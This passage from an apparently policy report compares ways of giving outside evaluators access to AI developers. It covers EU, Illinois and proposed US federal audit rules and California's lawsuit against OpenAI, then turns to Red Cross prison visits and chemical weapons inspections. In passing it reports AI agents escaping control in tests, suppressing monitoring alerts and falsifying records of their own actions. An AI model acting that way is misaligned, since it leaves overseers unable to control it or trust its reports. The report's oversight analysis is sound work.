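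Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request for information, gives a misleading answer or withholds access to the model. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can impose these fines from 2 August 2026.

Article 92 comes closer than the other instruments to a right to enter, but it provides access to models and does not cover premises, meetings or private talks with staff. An expert could use it to find out whether a model can help design a weapon, but the Commission would have to ask in writing whether managers had ignored a warning about that ability. Because the duties apply to models on the European market, it is doubtful that the Commission could have demanded access to the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

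The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way for developers of the most capable models to meet their duties under the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test a model for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. After release, they give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and would have to show by other means that it complied with the Act.

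### Illinois and the duty to hire an auditor

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later. Each year the developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. California and New York also have laws on the most capable models, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires an independent audit.

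The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The rule on financial interests would exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer. It might also exclude a business partner, as Accenture is to Anthropic, depending on how regulators read "financial interest".

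The law still leaves the developer considerable control. It chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different firm next year. If the two disagree about what is reasonably necessary, the auditor has to argue with its own client. But the developer must keep each unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years (DLA Piper, 2026). If it hid an embarrassing passage from the public, it would still have that passage on file if a court later asked for it.

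Two California proposals from 2025 dealt with auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give the developer of a certified model a defence against lawsuits over injury or damage. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that refused it would face no penalty. The legal defence would also give developers a reason to prefer lenient certifiers. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help people judge an auditor's record, but it would not oblige any developer to give an auditor access. In July 2026 DLA Piper described the Illinois law as the only American AI law with a third-party audit requirement.

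### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill with a stronger duty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925) would require two examinations that address different questions.

A yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. It would apply to any developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years. For developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, a licensed verifier would continually assess whether the framework itself was good enough. If a framework said that the developer would monitor its internal agents "where practical", and the developer monitored almost none of them, an auditor might have to report that it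 had complied, but a verifier could report that the promise was worthless.

Both kinds of examiner would have access to materials, records, staff and systems. The developer could make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. Its security rules for verifiers would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets, and verifiers would have to report any significant limit on their access. Verifiers would write a report at least every six months and send it to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not demand changes before officials saw it. Verifiers would also cover models that the developer used only internally. Under these terms, METR would not have needed to offer a silent exit, and the Hugging Face investigators would not have needed OpenAI's agreement on which weeks they could study.

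The developer would still choose its verifier, but the government would decide which verifiers to license. The government could withdraw a verifier's licence if the verifier approved a model that turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. A lenient verifier would therefore risk losing its licence. Verifiers would also have a reason to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness in every report, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

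Verifiers would apply a loose test. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines mainly as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, possible medical discoveries against a small chance of a biological attack. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could hire the more optimistic one.

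According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier who believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. Violating such an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

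The fine for denying access is smaller, up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that only just qualified for the upper tier would have revenue of about $4.6 million a day ($5 billion over 1,095 days), so a single continuing violation could cost it more than a fifth of its revenue. For a developer with twenty times the revenue, the same fine would be about 1 per cent. The European maximum rises with a company's turnover, so it remains a threat to the largest developers. Financial law has used a different penalty, exclusion from the market, against firms that block inspection of their auditors.

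The bill also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include any loss of control of a model, to the government within 72 hours. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger California's reporting law but would probably have counted as a critical safety incident under this bill.

### Where the bill stood in early December

The House sent HB9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). At the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties that cover recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI develops its own successors largely without people. METR assessed a closely related question at Anthropic in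 November, but only with the company's consent.

The rewritten bill would also preserve stricter state laws by making the federal rules a minimum, according to a summary that Trahan released on 19 November, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet released the full text. The July version barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in this area, and Trahan's office named the Illinois law as one of its targets.

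Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped to pass a summer AI bill before then. The article describes a federal testing centre with $100 million a year, which does not match the FRONTIER Act, so it may be referring to another of his proposals. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but a bill would still normally need President Trump's signature. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which neither the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

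Access would take time even if the bill passed quickly. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first verifier with spare capacity received its licence. If the bill became law in mid-2027 and officials used all their time, the hiring deadline would fall at the end of 2028 or later.

### How deep a required audit would go

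"Reasonably necessary" access could mean two weeks with some documents or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, that could specify access more exactly. Higher levels give the auditor more access to model internals, training processes, computing records, board papers and staff.

The first level (AAL-1) takes a few weeks and relies on the company's own statements. It was the best existing practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for capable models in general. For the leading companies they recommend AAL-2, which takes months of work with internal records and staff, and which METR's embedded team at Anthropic might reach. AAL-3 requires continuous monitoring and AAL-4 requires proof against deception; both remain research goals. A legislature could write the required level into law, so that a developer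 could not satisfy its duty with the shallowest audit. The FRONTIER Act leaves this to later regulations, which must set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments.

The levels also show why yearly audits can be too infrequent. Developers change their models and the software around them so often that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. Under the Illinois law, a developer could train and release a new model just after an audit and wait most of a year for the next one.

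AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Illinois's rules on fees and shareholdings protect an auditor's financial independence. An auditor also needs to control its methods and conclusions, and to be able to tell readers what it could not see. AEF-1 has no legal force, so a developer can ignore it, but a government could require auditors to meet it, much as building laws adopt engineers' technical standards.

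### Promises made to governments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Forbes reported in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it does not legally require companies to accept audits or give outsiders a right of access. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with four assessors partly as a way of meeting it. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, but a company that did so would risk displeasing a president who can grant or withhold government contracts.

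Government testing also depends on developers' consent. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested models before release under voluntary arrangements, and in late 2024 the two institutes worked together on testing one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model. In 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking some companies to give the government 30 days to review their models before release, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. This voluntary review period is longer than the week that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

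Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and do not need a developer's fees. They also don't sell a product that competes with Claude or ChatGPT, so they may be more neutral between two American developers than any rival company. But they are not neutral between an American developer and a Chinese one, because their own government wants its industry to win. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, promises protection from catastrophic risks without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive. An official with both aims may hesitate to suspend the country's best model when a foreign rival is catching up.

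A government may not be neutral at home either. Under the bill, a new official in the Department of Commerce would license verifiers. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats opened an inquiry in November into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family had influenced his decisions about a suspected chip smuggler. They also report that Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly to reinstate its chief executive. The inquiry had not established wrongdoing, but both episodes show why a developer might wonder whether the department would treat it the same as a better-connected competitor. Britain has less at stake in the contest between American companies, but it wants their investment and is home to Google's main AI laboratory, in London.

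### California's lawsuit as a last route

A court may still compel a company to give access when no inspector can. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance.

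During discovery, a stage of an American lawsuit, each side can make the other produce documents, answer written questions and send witnesses to testify under oath. A judge can punish a party that refuses. None of the evaluators inside OpenAI has such powers. Apollo must involve the company before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list, whereas a court could order that employee to testify.

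Bonta's office had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Citing the company's own reports to his office, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents slipped out of its control more than 80 times in tests. Not all of these incidents were necessarily attacks on other organisations. The figure bears on whether the Hugging Face breach was part of a wider pattern, a question outside the mandate that OpenAI agreed with the three outsiders who investigated the breach.

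Discovery is a poor substitute for regular monitoring. It begins after something has gone wrong, it can take years, and judges often keep trade secrets out of the public record. A settlement could end the case before much evidence came out. The state's lawyers also want to win, so they will look harder for evidence of fault than for evidence that the safeguards worked. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's complaint that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency. No court had ruled on the allegations when he filed them. Discovery may reveal the extent of any violations, but only for this company and the matters in dispute.

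The fines may matter little. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations. They could owe far more if it counted, for example, every customer misled by a statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. A court order requiring those changes could include an outside monitor who answers to the judge, which would give California something much like a right of access.

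The case also shows that a government can act against an industry it depends on. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The newspaper links half of the money to Anthropic and OpenAI, one of which Bonta sued.

### The case for compulsory access

A law that requires every developer to give outside monitors access removes the disadvantage of being the first to do so. In the two-company game, a fine for refusing access has the same effect if it is large and certain enough.

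California's lawsuit shows a legal risk of voluntary disclosure that the game leaves out. Bonta supports his case partly with OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Whatever the merits of the suit, other developers can see that people who sue them can use what they voluntarily disclose as evidence. If the law required the same disclosures from everyone, a company could not protect itself by saying less than its rivals.

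METR accepted some redactions in its pilot partly because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies. A verifier with a legal right to documents would have less reason to accept redactions, though it would still want the developer to hire it again.

### The case against

Compulsory audits can turn into checklists. When the law requires an audit of whether a developer has followed its own framework, the developer is safest writing a vague one and can most easily show compliance through paperwork. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at the December panel that lawmakers must first decide what an audit would measure and against which standards. His members would benefit from delay, but the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against catastrophes suggests he has a point. A developer might also use a favourable statutory audit as an excuse to end deeper voluntary access.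 To keep standards up, Brundage and colleagues want a body that supervises the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees the accountants who audit American listed companies.

There may also be too few qualified people. METR already struggles to hire researchers, and a legal duty would increase demand for them at every large developer at once. The European code excuses a company that cannot find an evaluator, and the FRONTIER Act delays its deadline until a licensed verifier can take on a client. Illinois sets a fixed date, so if good auditors are still scarce in 2028, developers there may hire poor ones to avoid breaking the law. But an early date could persuade more firms to train auditors, since few will invest in staff for a market that may never exist.

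Fiefia raised the conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, a problem Utah's lawmakers were trying to solve without expanding government. An authority could assign the auditors and fund them through a levy on every developer. This would bring an audit requirement much closer to a right of entry, but the authority would need officials with enough expertise to choose auditors well.

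No country's law reaches every competitor. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that trade in or with the United States, so it could in principle apply to a Chinese company with American customers. But an American verifier could not enter a laboratory in Beijing without China's permission. The European Commission could fine such a company for its business in Europe or restrict its model there, but it would have trouble checking what the company did in China. A national mandate can therefore end American developers' fear of granting access before their domestic rivals do, but they would still fear granting it before Chinese developers.

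## Red Cross visits to prisoners: access in return for confidentiality

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private organisation based in Geneva, has visited prisoners on opposing sides of wars for more than a century, although no court can force an army at war to let it in. Its delegates visit detainees in more than 90 countries, according to Garowe Online's *After 20 years of visits, ICRC calls for transfers*. They see far more of a prison than METR or Apollo Research sees of an AI company, but they normally don't tell the public what they see.

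The ICRC originally intended to leave work in war zones to each country's own Red Cross society, but people regarded these societies as too close to their governments. According to the ICRC's casebook, the societies themselves asked it to send staff whom all sides could accept as neutral.

The ICRC's independence is less obvious, because governments provide most of its money. The United States has long been its largest donor, including in years when delegates were visiting US-held prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. An AI evaluator with a similar relationship to OpenAI would struggle to claim independence. But the ICRC has many donors, and they have a reason to want an honest visitor, since an enemy may one day capture their own soldiers.

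### The legal right to visit

The ICRC's strongest rights come from the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 126 of the Third Convention covers prisoners of war, and Article 143 of the Fourth covers civilians whom a state detains in a war or an occupation. Under both, delegates may visit any place they choose where the state holds such people, and interview them without witnesses. The state may not limit how often delegates come or how long they stay. It may prohibit visits only for "reasons of imperative military necessity", and only as an exceptional and temporary measure. It has the right to approve individual delegates, much as OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team.

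These articles apply to wars between states and to occupations. In a civil war the ICRC relies on Article 3, common to all four Conventions, which lets an impartial humanitarian body offer its services to either side, though either may decline. ICRC (2017) claims a similar right to offer its services during unrest that falls short of armed conflict, and says this does not interfere in a state's internal affairs. The ICRC therefore enters some prisons by right and others by invitation. Most AI evaluators working in 2026 had access only by invitation.

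### A visit from first request to follow-up

Before it begins visiting, the ICRC asks the detaining authority to accept its standard procedures. The ICRC treats five of them as non-negotiable:

- access to every place of detention and every detainee whom the Conventions or an access agreement cover;
- access to all the premises that detainees use, or that the authority uses for them;
- private interviews with detainees whom the delegates choose;
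- repeat visits as often as necessary;
- a complete list of detainees, or permission to compile one.

Suppose an army holds 400 enemy soldiers in a former barracks. The ICRC writes to the defence ministry, which accepts the five conditions and supplies a list of their names. On the first morning the delegates explain their procedures to the commander, then walk through the whole site, including the kitchen, the latrines and the punishment cells. If they count only 385 men, they ask where the other 15 are.

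Private interviews take up most of the visit, and ICRC's *Respect for the life and dignity of the detainees* calls them the cornerstone of the visit. Delegates choose whom to speak to, so the commander cannot limit them to well-fed prisoners. They also register anyone they consider vulnerable, so that they can look for that person on the next visit.

If a prisoner tells the delegates that guards beat him, they can pass this on only with his express consent. He might refuse for fear that the guards will retaliate after the delegates leave. If several prisoners consent, the delegates can describe a pattern of beatings without naming anyone.

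At the end of the visit, the delegates discuss improvements with the commander, taking account of the resources he has. The ICRC then sends the authorities a confidential report. On the next visit, delegates check whether anything has changed and look for the prisoners they registered. If a man is missing and the commander says the army has moved him, they can ask to see him in his new prison.

The five conditions depend on one another. Without the list, the army could hide a prisoner whom the delegates had never heard of. Without repeat visits, no one would notice if a prisoner who had complained disappeared. Alain Aeschlimann, then the ICRC's head of protection, argues in *Protection of detainees* that visits are effective only if the organisation keeps to a constant and rigorous method. If the ICRC made an exception for one government, the next could cite it as a precedent.

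### When the ICRC speaks publicly

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) avoids publicly embarrassing the detaining authority in return for access and frank conversation. Under *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), which replaced guidelines from 1981, the ICRC keeps its findings confidential on the understanding that the authorities will take account of its recommendations. It also expects them to keep its reports confidential, because a government could otherwise publish only the flattering parts. If a government publishes an incomplete or inaccurate version, the ICRC reserves the right to release the full report.

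If private talks fail, the ICRC may discreetly ask for help from another government or organisation with influence over the detaining authority, provided it expects them to keep the matter confidential. It may then say publicly that its dialogue with the authority is going badly. At that stage it does not describe the violations in detail or reveal what it recommended. It makes the statement to put pressure on the authority and to prevent people from taking its silence for approval.

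The last resort is to condemn specific violations in public. The ICRC does so only if it considers that all four of these conditions hold:

1. The violations are major, and the party has repeated them or is likely to.
2. Delegates have seen them with their own eyes, or reliable and verifiable sources have established their existence and extent.
3. Confidential talks, and any discreet appeals to third parties, have failed to end them.
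4. Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

An example with invented numbers shows why the third condition matters. Suppose the ICRC visits ten prisons under one government, and private talks have a 20 per cent chance of ending serious abuse in each of them this year. Denouncing one prison would certainly end the abuse there, a gain of 0.8 over private talks. But it would carry a 50 per cent risk that the government bars the ICRC from the other nine, an expected loss of 0.9 (0.5 × 9 × 0.2), so silence is slightly better. If years of failure have reduced the chance that private talks work to 5 per cent, the gain from denunciation rises to 0.95 and the expected loss falls to about 0.2.

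The second condition can favour the worst offenders, because a government that admits delegates gives them the eyewitness evidence they would need to condemn it, while one that refuses them leaves the ICRC to rely on released prisoners and other sources. The ICRC partly makes up for this by stating publicly when it has no access. METR, by contrast, promised the companies in its pilot that they could leave without anyone knowing.

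### Protection from giving evidence

A promise of confidentiality would be worth little if a prosecutor could call the delegates as witnesses. The ICRC therefore does not testify about specific violations or give confidential documents to courts and investigators. It also will not act as a commission of inquiry.

International courts have accepted the ICRC's confidentiality. In 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to let prosecutors call a former ICRC interpreter as a witness in the Simić case, ruling that international law protected the ICRC's confidential information. The International Criminal Court's rules also protect this information, unless the ICRC waives the protection or has already made the information public. If the judges consider such evidence very important, they must seek an agreement with the ICRC. Protection in national courts depends more on local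 law and on the ICRC's agreements with each state.

Confidentiality means that the best witnesses to a war crime may never testify at the trial. The ICRC accepts this because a commander who expected a delegate to testify against him would probably refuse the next visit.

AI evaluators generally lack the ICRC's privilege against having to testify or hand over records. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California could ask a court to order METR to hand over its notes. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against telling an evaluator anything they would not want to see in court. Giving evaluators the ICRC's protection would remove that fear, but it would also let a company show its most damaging evidence to someone who could never testify about it.

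### Abu Ghraib and Guantánamo

In mid-October 2003, ICRC delegates visited Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison near Baghdad, and found prisoners naked in empty, completely dark cells. They broke off the visit and asked for an explanation. A military intelligence officer told them the treatment was "part of the process". The ICRC reported privately to American commanders, and in February 2004 it gave them a longer report on detention across Iraq.

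Guards went on abusing prisoners for weeks after the October visit. The army began a criminal investigation in January 2004, after a soldier handed over photographs. CBS broadcast some of them in April, and *The Wall Street Journal* published the February report in May, against the ICRC's wishes.

Delegates had seen some of the abuse during their visits, three months before investigators received the photographs, but private persuasion failed to stop it. Publicity might have stopped the abuse sooner, but the ICRC might also have lost access to thousands of other prisoners in Iraq. Nobody outside the ICRC and the governments concerned can tell how typical this failure was, because successful talks normally stay private too.

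Even the ICRC's detection of problems was incomplete, because it did not have access to every prisoner. Major General Antonio Taguba, who investigated Abu Ghraib for the army, found that a military police unit had moved six to eight unregistered prisoners around the site to hide them from an ICRC team. At Guantánamo, a 2003 camp manual made public in 2007 provided for some detainees to have no contact with the ICRC.

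The ICRC began visiting Guantánamo in January 2002. In October 2003 it said publicly that the detainees' mental health was suffering because they did not know their fate. In November 2004 *The New York Times* reported on a confidential ICRC report that described some of the treatment there as "tantamount to torture".

The leaks did not end the visits. Garowe Online reports that after 20 years the ICRC had made well over 100 visits to Guantánamo and was publicly urging the United States to transfer detainees it had cleared to leave. Access may therefore survive a breach of confidentiality better than the ICRC's caution suggests. However, the ICRC had not published the reports itself, and a government may forgive a leak more readily than a deliberate denunciation.

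### Refused access in the Russia-Ukraine war

Russia and Ukraine are both bound by the Third Geneva Convention, and each has held thousands of the other's soldiers. In July 2022 an explosion at Olenivka, in Russian-occupied territory, killed about 50 Ukrainian prisoners of war. The ICRC asked to visit the site but did not get in. That October it said publicly that it had visited hundreds of prisoners of war but had been unable to reach thousands more. President Zelensky accused it of inaction. The ICRC was still asking for full access in 2025.

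Russia and Ukraine have nevertheless exchanged thousands of prisoners. An exchange is easier to enforce than a right to visit, because each side gets its own people back as it hands over the other's. If Ukraine admits the ICRC to its camps, it can only hope that Russia will do the same later. Exchanges also allowed UN human rights monitors, whom Russia did not admit to its prisons, to learn about torture there by interviewing Ukrainians after their release.

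### Israel since October 2023

Israel had allowed ICRC visits to Palestinian security prisoners since 1967. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it stopped the visits and stopped telling the ICRC whom it was holding. Shany and Cohen (2026) put the number of such prisoners at more than 9,000 in the summer of 2026 in *Justice Delayed, Justice Denied?*.

The government argued, among other things, that visitors might leak information that endangered security and that Hamas was denying Israeli hostages any contact with the ICRC. Four Israeli human rights organisations challenged the ban in February 2024. The government asked for about 30 postponements, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 3 June 2026, after the last hostages had returned.

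The court unanimously struck down the ban. Justice Daphne Barak-Erez held that the exceptions in the Fourth Convention could justify restricting a particular person's contacts in particular circumstances, but not an indefinite ban on visits to thousands of people. She also wrote that "obligations under international law stand regardless of reciprocity", according to Sharon's *High Court annuls government ban on Red Cross visits*.

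A month before the ruling, the government had offered a compromise. Delegates could tour five facilities and meet prison staff, but they could not speak to detainees in private (Arnaout, 2026, *Israel continues to bar Red Cross representatives from meeting Palestinian detainees*). Barak-Erez found private interviews central to an ICRC visit and did not accept the offer as a substitute. Without private interviews, delegates could measure cells and look at food, but prisoners could not safely tell them about beatings.

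The ICRC took no part in the case. The petitioners had named it as a party, but it asked the court to remove it because it thought involvement might complicate its work in the region. An organisation that depends on a government's cooperation has reason to avoid suing that government, so the human rights groups had to defend the ICRC's access. AI evaluators may also need someone else to enforce their rights.

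Barak-Erez suggested that visits could help Israel refute claims of mistreatment. The ICRC's confidentiality limits this benefit, because Israel could point to the visits but could not publish the favourable parts of a report. The Israeli public has learned more from the country's own Public Defender's Office, whose inspectors, Sharon reports, found severe and systematic violence against Palestinian prisoners. The Justice Ministry released the inspectors' reports only after a year-long legal fight.

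The court set no deadline, and the ICRC was still waiting in the autumn. On 9 September a team toured parts of a military detention facility but met no detainees. ICRC (2026) called the tour a step towards "proper visits". Yohanan's *For first time since Oct. 7, Red Cross confirms it received list* reports that in October Israel gave the ICRC a list of the people it was holding. A Palestinian group that searches for missing people considered the list incomplete, according to Libnanews' *Palestinian prisoners*, but the ICRC could not check it without visits. In mid-November elDiarioAR's *Cómo Israel convirtió su sistema de prisiones en un arma* reported that Israel was still keeping ICRC teams out.

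### The UN subcommittee and Australia

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture has a broader right of entry than the ICRC has in peacetime. It works under an optional protocol to the UN's torture convention. The protocol came into force in 2006, and a state that ratifies it agrees in advance to visits anywhere it may be detaining people, including police cells and psychiatric wards.

| | ICRC | UN subcommittee |
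|---|---|---|
| **Right to visit** | Geneva Conventions in wars between states and occupations; elsewhere, the authority's consent | Protocol, in every state that has ratified it |
| **Notice** | Agrees on visits with the authority | Tells the state it is coming, but may arrive at a prison unannounced |
| **Interviews** | In private, with people the delegates choose | In private, with people the members choose |
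| **Report** | Confidential | Confidential unless the state asks for publication or publishes part of it |
| **If the state does not cooperate** | Discreet appeals, then public statements | The UN Committee against Torture may publish the report or make a statement |

A state may object to a visit to a particular place only for urgent and compelling reasons, such as a natural disaster or serious disorder there. The protocol also forbids officials from punishing anyone for giving the subcommittee information. OpenAI's staff might have welcomed similar protection after the dismissals of October 2026.

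Australia ratified the protocol in 2017, and the subcommittee arrived in October 2022 for a 12-day mission. The federal government cooperated, but the states run most of Australia's prisons. New South Wales refused to let the members into any of its facilities, and Queensland kept them out of inpatient mental health wards. The subcommittee suspended the mission on 23 October and ended it in February 2023 because the two states had still not agreed to unrestricted access. It had previously ended a mission this way only in Rwanda.

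The treaty gave the subcommittee a clear right to enter the prisons but no way to enforce it. The subcommittee could not fine New South Wales, whereas the European Commission can fine an AI developer that withholds access to a model. It could only make the refusal public, which embarrassed Australia, a country that presents itself as a supporter of human rights, but did not get the subcommittee into the prisons. By leaving, the members also gave up whatever they could have learned in the states willing to admit them. Had they stayed, other governments might have concluded that they could keep visitors out of a few prisons and still claim to have received a full visit.

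The episode also shows why an access agreement should bind whoever controls the building. A chief executive's promise of access may be of little use to an evaluator if a security department or a data centre's owner can refuse to carry it out.

### Reciprocity, victims and AI companies

Two enemies that hold each other's soldiers both have a reason to admit the ICRC. Rival AI developers have nothing comparable for a visitor to protect. Agreeing that each will admit monitors only if the other does would give them a similar interest, but one side's refusal could then become the other's excuse, as happened in Israel. The Conventions avoid this in law by making each state's duty unconditional. In practice, reciprocity does not fully explain access. Russia and Ukraine had strong reciprocal interests, but the ICRC still could not reach most of the prisoners. The United States admitted it to Guantánamo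 although al-Qaeda held hardly any American soldiers.

Private interviews work only if the victim knows what has happened and can describe it. Most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm are outside the company and do not know they are at risk. Employees are the closest substitute, but they could lose their jobs, and Apollo may speak only to those OpenAI approves. An evaluator can also question the model, but the developer has trained it to answer in certain ways, and some agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified records of their own actions.

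The case for confidentiality also depends on who the victims are. Delegates can ask a prisoner whether he wants them to repeat his story and judge whether publicity would help or endanger him. When a developer's model threatens the public, confidentiality keeps the people at risk uninformed. A purely private report might persuade a company to repair a safeguard, as Goodfire's work at OpenAI may do, but rival developers and legislators could not learn from it whether the repair had happened.

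The Red Cross's practice of registering prisoners and visiting them repeatedly could be adapted to AI developers, since neither step requires an enemy or a victim. A developer could give its evaluators a numbered list of every large training run and every model in internal use, and the evaluators could ask at each visit what had become of each one. The developer could leave a model off the list, much as US forces hid prisoners from the Red Cross at Abu Ghraib, according to the Taguba report. Evaluators could look for missing models by comparing the list with a cloud provider's bills for computing power.

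## Chemical and nuclear inspectors: checking a site without taking its secrets

Red Cross delegates may see almost everything in a prison because they keep what they see confidential. Arms inspectors report to governments that may be enemies of the state they inspect, so their treaties also limit what they see. The main method is managed access, which lets the inspected party hide particular secrets if it answers the inspectors' question by other means. This is especially important at chemical plants, because the equipment that makes a nerve agent can look much like the equipment that makes an insecticide. Inspectors may therefore need to check insecticide makers, which have trade secrets to protect from competitors.

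Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit plants that member states have declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, declared or not, and the accused state may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

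### From notice to departure

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the procedure in full. For a site that the state has not declared, these are the deadlines, counted in hours from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, such as an airport:

| Hour | Step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The OPCW has told the state which site the inspectors will visit |
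| 0 | The inspectors arrive at the point of entry |
| 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the boundary that the accuser requested, or proposes a wider one |
| 36 | The inspectors have reached the boundary, where they watch the exits and may take samples |
| 108 | The state lets them inside |
| 192 | The inspection ends after 84 hours of access, unless the state agrees to extend it |

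A state that gets the minimum notice and uses all the time allowed has five days between learning which site is under suspicion and opening it. The whole process can take eight and a half days, not counting briefings.

A plant could rinse out a reactor in five days, but inspectors may take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water in a 50-metre band around the boundary from the moment they reach it. They may also check departing vehicles, though not people or private cars. A production line would therefore be hard to remove, although a manager could still carry out documents.

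No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may serve on the team. The accuser may send an observer, who can make recommendations that the inspectors are free to reject.

### A plant with a secret process

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the state over each place they want to see. The state must allow as much access as it can, but it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering them all. It may limit sample analysis to showing whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. In exceptional cases, it may let only individual inspectors into part of the site.

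Suppose a company makes an insecticide with a secret catalyst, and a hostile state believes that the same plant makes the nerve agent sarin. Before the inspectors enter, staff clear the recipes from the desks, switch off the control room displays and cover the catalyst feed. The inspectors ask to wipe the inside of the reactor's pipes and take sediment from the drains. The company agrees, provided that the instrument doesn't record everything in the samples, since a full analysis would identify the catalyst. The analysis software compares each reading with a library of treaty chemicals and displays only the matches. It finds none. The test can detect sarin production even after the sarin itself has gone, because sarin breaks down in water into a compound that this insecticide would not leave behind.

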